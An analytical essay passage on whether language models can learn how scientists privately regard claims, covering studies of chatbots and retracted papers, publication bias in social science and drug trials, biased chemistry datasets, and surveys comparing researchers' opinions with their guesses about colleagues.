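This argument is about what information reaches a model, so making models better at reasoning doesn't directly answer it. It is weakest in assuming that because physicists learn a paper's standing in conversation, nobody could learn it another way. The written record might still hold enough evidence for a good reader to work it out.

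### Puzzles put to chatbots

Collins and Thorne asked a panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, but did not give Clapham's paper to any model. All the chatbots said no, and many mentioned Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 study, which started the scare. These answers reflected the claim's standing among scientists, but its collapse had been international news. Collins and Thorne meant the answers as a baseline, and planned to repeat the question while an inquiry by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, added to the literature.

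Their other main test used the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. One of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant chooses a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different one to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the boxes had glass doors, and it recommended swapping although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think people had discussed Fraser's version online in the meantime, or developers had added a correction by hand.

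Collins then invented a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. The result counts against their explanation, because probably no one had written about that version before.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne set the Monty Hall problem after an apocalypse. All 20 models advised swapping to win the car, while all ten people whose answers they used considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. The comparison wasn't quite even. The people had just been through an explanation of the ordinary puzzle, which may have prompted them to look for a twist, and Collins and Thorne discarded four other replies, two of them for giving no reasons. They predict that models will answer the apocalypse version correctly within a year or two of the article's publication. Better reasoning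 would also produce that result, so it would not show which explanation is right.

In the 2026 study that used papers from viXra, Collins and colleagues also gave models a test closer to specialist physics. They asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't detect such a heavy pair because its signal's frequency would be too low. But the neutron star limit is in textbooks, so a lack of access to physicists' conversations can't explain why most of the models missed it.

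### Whether models improve only because people write more

Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". On this view, people solve a problem and write about it, and the next model learns the solution. Elsewhere they are more careful and allow that larger models and better training methods help too.

The strong version does not fit a mathematical result that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Their system, FunSearch, paired a language model that wrote short programs with an automatic scorer that kept the best ones for the model to build on. They tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch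 found a larger set than any previously known, so the model could not have learned that set from human writing.

Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. The cap set search fits this fairly well, since a program could score every suggestion and the system could try a great many. But if models can produce new results in such fields, not all of the models' progress comes from absorbing what people have already written.

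This doesn't affect their argument about access. Although a program can check a set of points without any information about what mathematicians think of one another's work, it can't check in the same way whether gravitational-wave physicists still take a 1996 paper seriously.

### Whether chatbots notice retractions

Journals retract papers publicly, usually with a notice that gives the reason, so learning of a retraction doesn't require access to private conversations. This makes retracted papers an easy test of whether models learn from text how a field regards a paper. The test is imperfect because journals also retract papers for duplicate publication or missing consent, and the findings of those papers may be sound.

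*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the others had corrections or published concerns. The model graded each article's quality 30 times on the scale the UK uses to assess university research. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Nearly three-quarters of the articles received average grades between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

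They also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It called the claims true in 44% of its answers, partly true in 13%, consistent with research in another 10%, and false in 1%. One claim it endorsed, about the earliest species of cheetah, rested on a single forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. The model's answers were more careful about public health. Three of the five claims it cast doubt on in all ten answers concerned COVID-19, which fits the idea that models do best where many people have written about a claim's failure.

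The grading task never asked about retraction, so the model might have had the information and not used it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three models directly, without web access, whether 161 articles had been retracted. All of them had been, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models often gave incorrect explanations even for the retractions they recognised.

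Still, the models had learned something about retractions. All three flagged the same 14 articles as retracted, when independent guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of about half an article. On a comparison set of ordinary articles, they made only 28 false claims of retraction in nearly 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. This comparison overstates their accuracy a little, because the retracted articles were famous and most of the others weren't, so some correct answers may reflect a notorious topic rather than information about the retraction. The models don't seem to have relied on evaluating the science, since when Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the ordinary articles, they reported errors in most of the articles from every journal.

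AI tools that can search the web are able to look up retractions, but they still sometimes present retracted papers without a warning. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, including the ten most cited. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers, a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools marketed specifically for research did not get all five right for any article. One of these, SciSpace, included the retracted article without a warning in its overviews of 8 of the 15 topics. The researchers scored strictly, marking "heavily criticized" as wrong because it doesn't say that the article was retracted,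 although the phrase is quite informative about the article's standing.

The problem persists in newer versions. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This was one question to one chatbot, but it was asked in October 2026. People make the same mistake, and 19 of the 94 citations of Wansink's paper came after the retraction.

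*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems that write research papers with the formula 1 − r/c, where c is the number of citations that support a claim and r is how many of those are to retracted work without a warning. A paper with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted study without a warning, would score 0.95. Most systems would score close to 1 on ordinary topics because retractions are rare, so the score is informative mainly in disputed areas or those with a lot of fraud.

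These failures don't support Collins and Thorne's argument directly, because retraction notices are public. They do show that a judgement can be in the record without affecting a model's answer. If a model's answers don't reflect formal retractions, they seem even less likely to reflect that specialists have quietly stopped citing a paper.

### Traces of standing in the text

Specialists' opinions of a paper do affect where they publish, whom they cite and what they leave out, and others could use these patterns as indirect evidence. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a project on detecting retracted biomedical articles, prompts a model to weigh the reputations of the journal, the authors and their institutions, and to check whether any email address looks institutional. Several of Collins's eight grounds could be added to a prompt like that.

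Models already seem to use an author's reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues with papers by Joachim Boldt, who tops the site's list of researchers with the most retractions. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, made up of 50 retracted papers by Boldt, 50 of his that were still valid and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, but only about 4.5% of those by the namesakes. Flagging Boldt's valid papers as retracted was an error, but it makes more sense as a guess about their standing, since a specialist might well be wary of anything else by him.

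Citation counts alone are a poor guide to which papers scientists ignore. Wakefield's paper had more than 2,100 citations on Google Scholar by August 2015, over 30 from that year. A low count may just mean that a paper was dull. In high-energy physics, between 6% and 11% of the published papers that Collins and colleagues counted had no citations except from their own authors.

But a low citation count means more when the claim is important. Physicists would be unlikely to overlook a real link between gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts, yet Weber's 1996 paper claiming one had only eight citations after 19 years. Three of those were by Collins, one was by a journalist and one was by Weber's wife, the astronomer Virginia Trimble. A 2008 paper that re-analysed and defended the supernova result had one citation, in a footnote to a PhD thesis. A reader could guess from these counts that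 specialists didn't believe either claim, because they would have cited the papers more if they had. Readers no longer have to guess about Weber's paper, because Collins has published articles explaining that the field ignored it.

This kind of inference needs more than the text of the paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI system doing research has to know who made a claim, when, on what evidence, and whether anyone later corrected, challenged or replicated it. Some of that information takes years to accumulate, and a paper posted last week usually has no citations. At the time of the 2017 note, the 2015 Casimir paper had five, including two by its own author, one by close collaborators and one that was highly critical.

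## Results and doubts that stay out of print

A model can read a paper that specialists ignore, but if a researcher drops an experiment that didn't work, there may be no text to read. Selective publication is the tendency for some results or opinions to reach print more often than others. A short calculation shows how much it can mislead a reader who trusts every paper.

### How selection changes the proportions

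Bayes' rule relates how common a result is among published studies to how common it is among all the studies that anyone ran:

P(result | published) = P(published | result) × P(result) / P(published)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(published | result) is the chance that a study with that result reaches print.

Suppose 100 research groups try a new method and it works for 30 of them. If the groups publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, 24 papers will report success and 14 will report failure. That means 63% of the papers report success with a method that worked for 30% of the groups, even though all 38 papers may be accurate.

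The groups here publish successes at 4 times the rate of failures, which multiplies the odds of success in the literature by 4. The true odds are 30 to 70, so the published odds are 120 to 70, meaning about 63% of published results are successes. If the groups published half as much of everything, the literature would be half the size and just as misleading. Reading more of it wouldn't help, because a thousand papers selected in the same way would still show about 63%. If the two rates were equal, the record would be incomplete but its proportions would be right.

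A reader who knew the ratio could divide by it and get back to 30%. But working it out requires a list of the unpublished studies. Most fields have no such list, and outsiders have none for the research that AI companies keep private.

### Studies that nobody wrote up

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used one of the exceptions, TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Researchers send in proposals, other scholars review them, and TESS carries out the successful ones on representative samples of American adults. Franco and colleagues looked for papers based on each of the 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found nothing. They could establish the results of 221 studies and what had happened to them. They called a result strong if it supported all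 or most of the study's hypotheses, and null if all or most were unsupported.

| Result | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 21% |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 49% |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 62% |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null ones to be published. Null results made up 22% of the studies but only 9% of the published ones. Most of this loss happened before any journal saw a manuscript. Once authors had written a paper, its chances of publication no longer depended significantly on the result. But 31 of the 48 null studies were never written up, so even a language model trained on every unpublished manuscript in these fields would have missed them.

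Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish a null result, even when they found it interesting. Nine had put other projects first. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Their null results, which came from stronger samples, stayed unpublished.

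The problem has since shrunk, at least for this kind of study. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed researchers who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Of the 107 projects TESS funded, authors had published 75% of those with significant results and 46% of those without. The gap had fallen from 41 percentage points to 29, mainly because more researchers wrote up their null results. The comparison is rough, since the newer survey asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance and had no "mixed" category. In the published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), they again trace the remaining gap to scholars who choose not to write up their results.

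Journals accepted 81% of the papers with null results that funded researchers submitted and 82% of those with significant results. Researchers may have submitted only their best null results, so this doesn't prove that editors are indifferent to results, but it suggests that many researchers gave up on publishing too early. Few of them would defend leaving null results unpublished. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, *The benefits of sharing null results*, 85% of about 11,000 researchers called sharing such results somewhat or very important, though people who care about the subject were probably more likely to respond.

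### Trials that changed on the way into journals

Bayes' rule as used above assumes that a published paper reports its result correctly. That assumption failed in the literature on antidepressants. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application. They state in advance how they will analyse the trial, and later hand over the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with what appeared in journals.

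The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 3 were published as negative or questionable, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result. A doctor reading the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%.

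Unpublished trials explain only about half of that difference. If the 51 published trials had been reported with the FDA's verdicts, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. The rest of the difference comes from 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive but that were published as positive. Nine of the 11 articles left out the main outcome the company had chosen in advance, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable finding.

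The average advantage over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. The journals therefore overstated how well the drugs worked, though each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so a few of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles.

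Some of the missing evidence was already public. The FDA had posted its reviews of the four newer drugs on its website but had released those of the eight older ones only through freedom of information requests. Training data that included the FDA's site might have contained both versions of a trial, but something in training would have had to lead the model to favor a regulator's statistical review over a journal article.

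### The size of the filter across a field

TESS and the FDA cover narrow areas where someone kept a list of studies. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, estimated the filter for a whole discipline that has no such list. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify 101,475 political science articles published since 2010. Of the nearly 40,000 that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract. Only 1.7% reported null results alone, and that share hardly changed in 15 years.

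To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues worked out how many null results there ought to be. An earlier estimate put the average power of a test in political science, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 25%. They assumed generously that three-quarters of the hypotheses people test are true, and that a test of a false one comes out significant 5% of the time. The share of tests with a significant result should then be

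0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20

and the other 80% should be null. If a study runs five independent tests, the chance that all five are null is 0.8⁵, or about a third. So roughly a third of studies should have nothing significant to report, and papers like that almost never appear. For the observed numbers to come out, such a study must have less than a 4% chance of being in print with a null result in its abstract. Over a range of assumptions, significant results came out between ten and a hundred times as likely as null ones to enter the record.

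This is far more than the factor of three at TESS. Part of the difference is that Briggs and colleagues count everything that keeps a null result out of an abstract. An author may mention it only in an appendix, or try other analyses until one reaches significance. TESS studies are also unusual because they have passed review, have large samples, and have authors who worked to win the grant. Unlike the raw count of abstracts, the larger figure also depends on assumptions about statistical power and how often political scientists are right, which nobody can observe directly.

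Null results seem somewhat more likely to be published when researchers commit to a study in advance. Among political science articles whose authors had registered their plans beforehand, 6.3% of abstracts reported only null results. Briggs and colleagues also cite a comparison from psychology, where 96% of standard articles had significant results but only 44% of registered reports did. Journals accept registered reports before the results are known. Researchers who choose this format may also be testing riskier ideas, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

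A study of economics suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered for 318 randomised trials. Eight to nine years later, 58% of the hypotheses had no publicly available result. But of the results that were available, 64% were null. The team then sent some authors a partly completed report on their own trial and asked them to fill in the blanks. The results they supplied had the same mix of null and significant findings as those already available.

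If the recovered results are typical of all the missing ones, the two publication rates in Bayes' rule are about equal for these trials, and the published record is incomplete but not biased. They may not be typical, because authors supplied only about a tenth of the missing results. About half of the hypotheses whose absence authors explained came from trials that were never properly run or produced no data. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues conclude that reluctance to report null results only partly explains the missing results.

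The economics and political science figures are easier to reconcile than they look because they measure different things. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues looked for an estimate for each registered hypothesis, while Briggs and colleagues looked at what authors chose to put in an abstract. A paper can report a dozen null results in its tables and open its abstract with the one significant result. A model trained mostly on abstracts will have a much more favorable picture of a field's results than one trained on the tables.

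### Two ways of talking about the same work

A paper could report a null result, but it has no obvious place for a hunch, a suspicion, or the story of how the work really went. In a 1963 radio talk called *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the standard paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work, though he wasn't accusing anyone of making up data. The paper presents the observations first and the conclusions last, as if the scientist had collected facts with no prior ideas and then noticed what they implied. He thought scientists start from a guess and use it to decide which observations are worth making.

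For *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed more than 30 biochemists who worked on how cells make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and compared the interviews with the same people's papers. In print, the biochemists used what Gilbert and Mulkay called the empiricist repertoire, in which the data lead to the conclusion and the scientist hardly appears. In the interviews, they often switched to a contingent repertoire, in which beliefs also depend on personality, training, rivalry and luck.

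One of their examples is a paper proposing that a cell needs energy to release ATP from the enzyme that makes it, but not to form the ATP there. The paper introduces the idea by citing a long-held assumption and recent results from several laboratories that suggest otherwise. In an interview, one of the researchers recalled the head of the laboratory rushing into a seminar, pulling two junior colleagues to the back of the room and explaining the idea in about half a minute. The researcher accepted it almost at once because he or she was already inclined to believe something similar, and they designed the experiments afterwards.

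The biochemists also tended to say that they held their own views because of the evidence, but when they explained why a rival was wrong, they talked about stubbornness, prejudice or a failure to understand the theory. Opinions like these are a substantial part of what a newcomer learns from colleagues, and journals don't print them.

Gilbert and Mulkay warned against treating the interview as the truth and the paper as a polished fiction. Someone who describes a flash of insight to an interviewer is also constructing a version of events for an audience. The biochemists they studied gave different accounts on different occasions, and sometimes within a single interview. The biochemists even disagreed about how far the field agreed, partly because they had different ideas of who belonged to it and what accepting the main theory involved. Gilbert and Mulkay therefore thought sociologists should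 study how scientists construct these accounts instead of trying to pick out the correct one.

A reader who wants to know a field's view doesn't have to go that far. What researchers say can be partly checked against what they do, as it was for the physicists who told Collins they would ignore the paper against LIGO. But the warning applies to every survey and interview about what researchers privately think, because people answering a sociologist, even anonymously, are still speaking to an audience. A model trained mostly on papers has the opposite problem, since it has seen far more of researchers' impersonal accounts than of their personal ones.

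### Doubts that people hide

Some doubts stay out of print because expressing them can hurt a person's reputation. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that perceived social pressure leads people to misstate what they want, which is called preference falsification, and also what they believe. One person's statement rarely changes the outcome of a public dispute, so people deciding what to say mostly weigh their reputation against the discomfort of not speaking their mind.

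In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, Kuran used a small example to show how little public statements may reveal. Ten people dislike a government to varying degrees. Each will oppose it openly once a certain percentage of the ten already do, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks out, which makes 10%, and nobody else follows. Now suppose a bad week lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10. That person joins, which makes 20%, so the next one joins, and this continues until nine of the ten openly oppose the government, even though only one person's feelings have changed.

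The example may exaggerate how much researchers hide their doubts, because scientists who question a popular method risk hostile reviews rather than persecution by the secret police, and some build careers on being contrary. But it does show why a scarcity of dissenting papers is poor evidence that hardly anyone has doubts, or that the field's views won't change soon.

Direct evidence is hard to find because it requires a record of what the same people said in private and in public. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is one of the few groups with both. All 19 participants join the discussion, and 12 of them vote. The committee publishes the vote immediately and the Minutes, a summary it approves, three weeks later. It releases a word-for-word transcript after five years.

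In October 1993 the members learned that the public would eventually read these transcripts. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) reports that expressed disagreement then fell by almost half in the transcripts and by more in the Minutes. This is what Kuran's argument predicts. But there was no comparison committee whose transcripts stayed secret, so something else about the period may have contributed.

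Ortiz and Rodrigo mainly wanted to know whether the committee's discussions contain anything useful that public forecasts lack. They built a statistical forecast of US economic growth over the coming year from 123 public data series, then added one measure of the committee's deliberation at a time. Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of possible outcomes. They scored the forecasts against actual growth for 70 quarters, from late 2008 to early 2026, using only earlier data for each one.

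Ortiz and Rodrigo improved the forecast by adding a measure of disagreement that showed in the discussion but not in the vote. The measure was an index by Tsang and Yang, who trained a model on the language of formal dissents and applied it to the Minutes of every meeting. It reduced the forecast's error score by 4.1% overall and by 5.6% in the middle of the range. Adding the growth projections that committee members publish didn't improve the forecast. Professional forecasters' estimates of growth were too low by an average of 0.5 percentage points when hidden disagreement was above its median, and too high by an average of 0.7 points when it was below.

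For the 41 quarters that the transcripts cover, the disagreement index based on the Minutes reduced the error in the growth forecast by 3.8%. Disagreement measured from the full transcripts made the forecast less accurate, even though the transcripts are closer to what members said behind closed doors. Ortiz and Rodrigo suggest that the Minutes filter the discussion, and that the disagreement the committee chooses to write down is the informative part. The test was about predicting growth, so it doesn't show which document better represents what the members believed.

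The result is fairly fragile. Because the forecasts overlap, the 70 quarters amount to about 20 independent observations. The gain disappears if the statistical method shrinks the index's influence as strongly as that of the 123 other series, and another measure of disagreement from the same Minutes didn't help. Still, this case is more hopeful for a language model than the TESS studies that nobody wrote up, because the useful material was in a public document. Someone who looked only at the votes and the official projections would have missed it.

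### Chemistry models that learned what was popular

A system trained on a selective record can learn the habits of the people who chose what went into it. Chemists saw this some years ago with models much simpler than today's language models.

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied a family of crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with amines, a class of nitrogen-containing molecules. 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported compounds. The team ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found no correlation between an amine's popularity and its success. Models trained on a small set of random experiments made better predictions than models trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

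The old laboratory notebooks that Jia and colleagues examined included unpublished reactions, yet they showed the same bias towards familiar conditions. So this bias began before publication, when chemists decided what to try. Publishing every failure would not have removed it, because chemists had never tried some of the amines.

In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues trained several kinds of model on more than 10,000 published examples of the Suzuki reaction, which drug chemists constantly use to join two pieces of a molecule. They then had the models choose the best solvent and base for a new pair of pieces. None did meaningfully better than always suggesting whatever chemists had used most often. Beker and colleagues blamed chemists' habits and the shortage of published failures. More sophisticated models didn't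 help, which suggests that the published data lacked the information needed to choose well.

A language model has an advantage over these systems because it also reads what chemists write about their choices. A remark in a thesis that everyone uses a certain solvent because the laboratory next door does would strongly suggest that the solvent's popularity means little. Without such remarks, a language model is in much the same position as the earlier systems, since thousands of papers using the same solvent look like thousands of recommendations.

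New data did help with the Suzuki reaction. One remedy is to train on failed experiments as well as successes, and another is to stop choosing experiments out of habit. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (2022), Angello and colleagues, who included several of the same chemists, used a model to pick the experiments for which its predictions were least certain. A robot ran them, and the results went back into the model. The conditions they found gave twice the average yield of a widely used standard recipe.

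## Why the opinions written most often are not the ones held most widely

Even if researchers published every failed experiment and every private doubt, the public record would still misrepresent opinion in many fields, because some people write far more than others.

### Counting pages instead of people

Let vᵢ be 1 if researcher i holds a certain view and 0 if not, and let nᵢ be the number of pieces that researcher writes about it, all of them honest. The share of the text that favours the view is

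share of text = Σnᵢvᵢ / Σnᵢ

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of researchers gives the average of n × v over the average of n. The covariance of n and v, written Cov(n, v), is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Substituting it in gives

share of text = average of v + Cov(n, v) / average of n

The average of v is the share of researchers who hold the view. The other term is the error, which is positive if researchers who hold the view write more on average than those who don't, and zero if both groups write the same amount on average.

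If 20 researchers in a field of 100 hold a view and write ten pieces each, while the other 80 reject it and write one piece each, there will be 200 pieces in favour and 80 against. The view then accounts for 71% of the pieces, although only 20% of the researchers hold it. As with selective publication, reading more text of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

A reader could recover the 20% figure by counting authors instead of pieces, but only if every researcher has written about the question. Those who never write about it are missing from both counts.

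The philosophers who write most about God probably hold very different views on the subject from the rest of their profession. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports a 2009 survey of the faculty of 99 leading philosophy departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. Among respondents who took a side on whether God exists, 87% of non-specialists favoured atheism, but only 21% of specialists in philosophy of religion did. Just 47 of the 931 respondents listed that specialism, though they presumably write much of what philosophers publish about God. Nobody has counted how much each group writes, but if, for illustration, each specialist wrote 50 pieces on the subject for every one by each other respondent, about 60% of the text would favour theism, even though 83% of respondents who took a side favoured atheism. A reader might reasonably care more about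 the specialists' views, which the text would reflect better.

### Views too settled to state

Researchers may also say little about a view because nearly all of them share it. Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts of climate papers from 1991 to 2011 for *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Only 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, and 66.4% took no position. Of those that took a position, 97.1% endorsed it. When authors rated their own papers, the share taking no position fell to 35.5%, perhaps because full papers include things that abstracts leave out.

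One critic treated the abstracts with no position as failing to endorse the view. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues reply in *Consensus on consensus* (2016) that the same method would find no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists rarely affirm it in their papers. They also compare the count with surveys and other studies, which put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%. So the text matches opinion here, as long as the reader leaves out the papers that take no position. But the two could have differed. If 3% of scientists had dissented and had each written ten times as many papers as their colleagues, they would have produced almost a quarter of the papers that took a position.

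### How well philosophers know philosophy

People in a field read its literature and talk to one another, so one might expect them to know what their colleagues think. A metasurvey tests this by asking people to give their own opinions and to guess how their colleagues will answer.

Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers to answer thirty questions, and 47% did. They also asked philosophers to estimate what percentage of this group would favour each answer, and 216 members of the group took part. After they removed answers such as "undecided" and rescaled the rest, the average error was 14.8 percentage points. On a question with two answers, that is like expecting an even split when the real one is about 65 to 35.

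Many of these errors were in the same direction, so averaging the guesses didn't remove them. Philosophers expected an even split on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on how the world is. Of those who took a side, 71% accepted the distinction. Philosophers also guessed that 68% would call aesthetic value subjective, but 46% did. They picked the wrong leading answer on four of the thirty questions, and on sixteen they picked the right majority but underestimated its size. On five they were within 1.2 points.

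Bourget and Chalmers explain how philosophers' mistakes about their colleagues' views can affect what they write. A philosopher who accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction, but believes that most colleagues reject it, may leave it out of an article that it would have strengthened. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a field's received wisdom depends less on what most members believe than on what most members think the majority believes. A language model trained on the field's articles would learn this received wisdom.

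### What NLP researchers thought in 2022

Bourget and Chalmers's PhilPapers surveys inspired a similar project in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues conducted the survey for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) in May and June 2022. They sought active researchers, defined as people with at least two recent publications at the field's main conferences and journals. About 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them (5%) responded.

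Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements about the state of the field, the value of scale, research directions, language understanding, the risks of AI, and ethics. There was no neutral option, though they could call a question ill-posed or say they didn't know enough. They then guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. These are some of the largest gaps:

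| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should take more from fields such as linguistics and cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Solving some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 31–38% | 50% |

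Respondents guessed accurately on some well-known controversies. They expected 49% to agree that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did. Confidence did not predict accuracy, and respondents who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 points for those who were slightly confident.

These opinions date from several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would be a mistake to quote them as current. Later surveys have covered narrower subjects. For example, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) covers what researchers mean by intelligence, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) covers whether paid online workers now let chatbots do their tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 questions about scaling and linguistic structure,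 so we don't know how far NLP researchers' opinions have moved.

### Why insiders guess wrong

Part of the error may arise because people with no idea what their colleagues think guess something near 50%, which pulls the average towards the middle. The bands have a similar effect, because Michael and colleagues counted each one as its midpoint, so no guess could be lower than 10% or higher than 90%. These effects could account for much of the gap on scaling or benchmarks, but not the gap on linguistic structure, where the true figure was 50% and the guesses were well below it. They also can't explain why philosophers' guesses about aesthetic value fell on the wrong side of 50%.

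A loud minority may also have shaped people's impressions. Michael and colleagues suspect this happened with views about restricting authors from circulating papers under anonymous review. Such restrictions had 63% support, but the average guess was 51%, and opponents had been arguing against them on Twitter. Only 18% of respondents routinely posted about their work there, while 58% followed but seldom posted. As in the worked example, a small group was writing for a large audience. But the paper doesn't show that frequent posters held different views from everyone else, or that the 21% who stayed off Twitter guessed better.

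People may also misjudge their field because they remember it as it used to be. Younger philosophers guessed more accurately (the correlation between year of birth and accuracy was 0.29), but this is weak evidence for that explanation, because accuracy was also higher among people who held some of the views whose popularity the profession underestimated. Outdated impressions are also unlikely to explain why NLP researchers overestimated enthusiasm for scaling, since scaling was the newer idea.

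Psychologists would probably have expected the philosophers to overestimate support for their own views. *A plea for minimally biased naturalistic philosophy* describes a 1977 study in which Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a board that said "repent". Those who agreed guessed that 63.5% of their peers would too, while those who refused guessed that 23.3% would. The philosophers instead underestimated support for their own views, by 2.5 points on average. They may still have shared the students' tendency, because most people hold majority views and the philosophers underestimated most majorities anyway.

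Finally, the guesses could be right and the survey wrong. Academics made up 73% of the NLP respondents, and 85% of them wanted more ideas from other fields, compared with 68% of respondents in industry. Both shares are well above the guess of 53%, so oversampling academics can't explain that gap. For the guess about scaling to be right, about 49% of nonrespondents would have to agree with the statement, nearly three times the rate among respondents. That seems unlikely, but with a 5% response rate, the survey can't rule it out.

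The data therefore show that guessing towards the middle isn't the whole explanation, but they can't separate loud minorities from the other causes.

### Comparing opinion with the text itself

A metasurvey compares a field's opinions with insiders' guesses about them. Those guesses draw on conversations and conference talks as well as text, so the 47% guess about scaling doesn't mean that 47% of NLP papers or posts favoured it. The result still matters for language models because researchers publish their guesses. A model trained on an introduction containing "most of the field now believes" is learning from one insider's estimate, and the metasurveys suggest that such estimates are often 15 or 20 points off.

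*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the opinions of 1,675 people, mostly readers of the American Physical Society's magazine and members of the society. Only 54% thought black holes preserve the information that falls into them, although some accounts describe physicists as broadly agreed on this. The survey has a similar limit, because it didn't count how many papers take each side.

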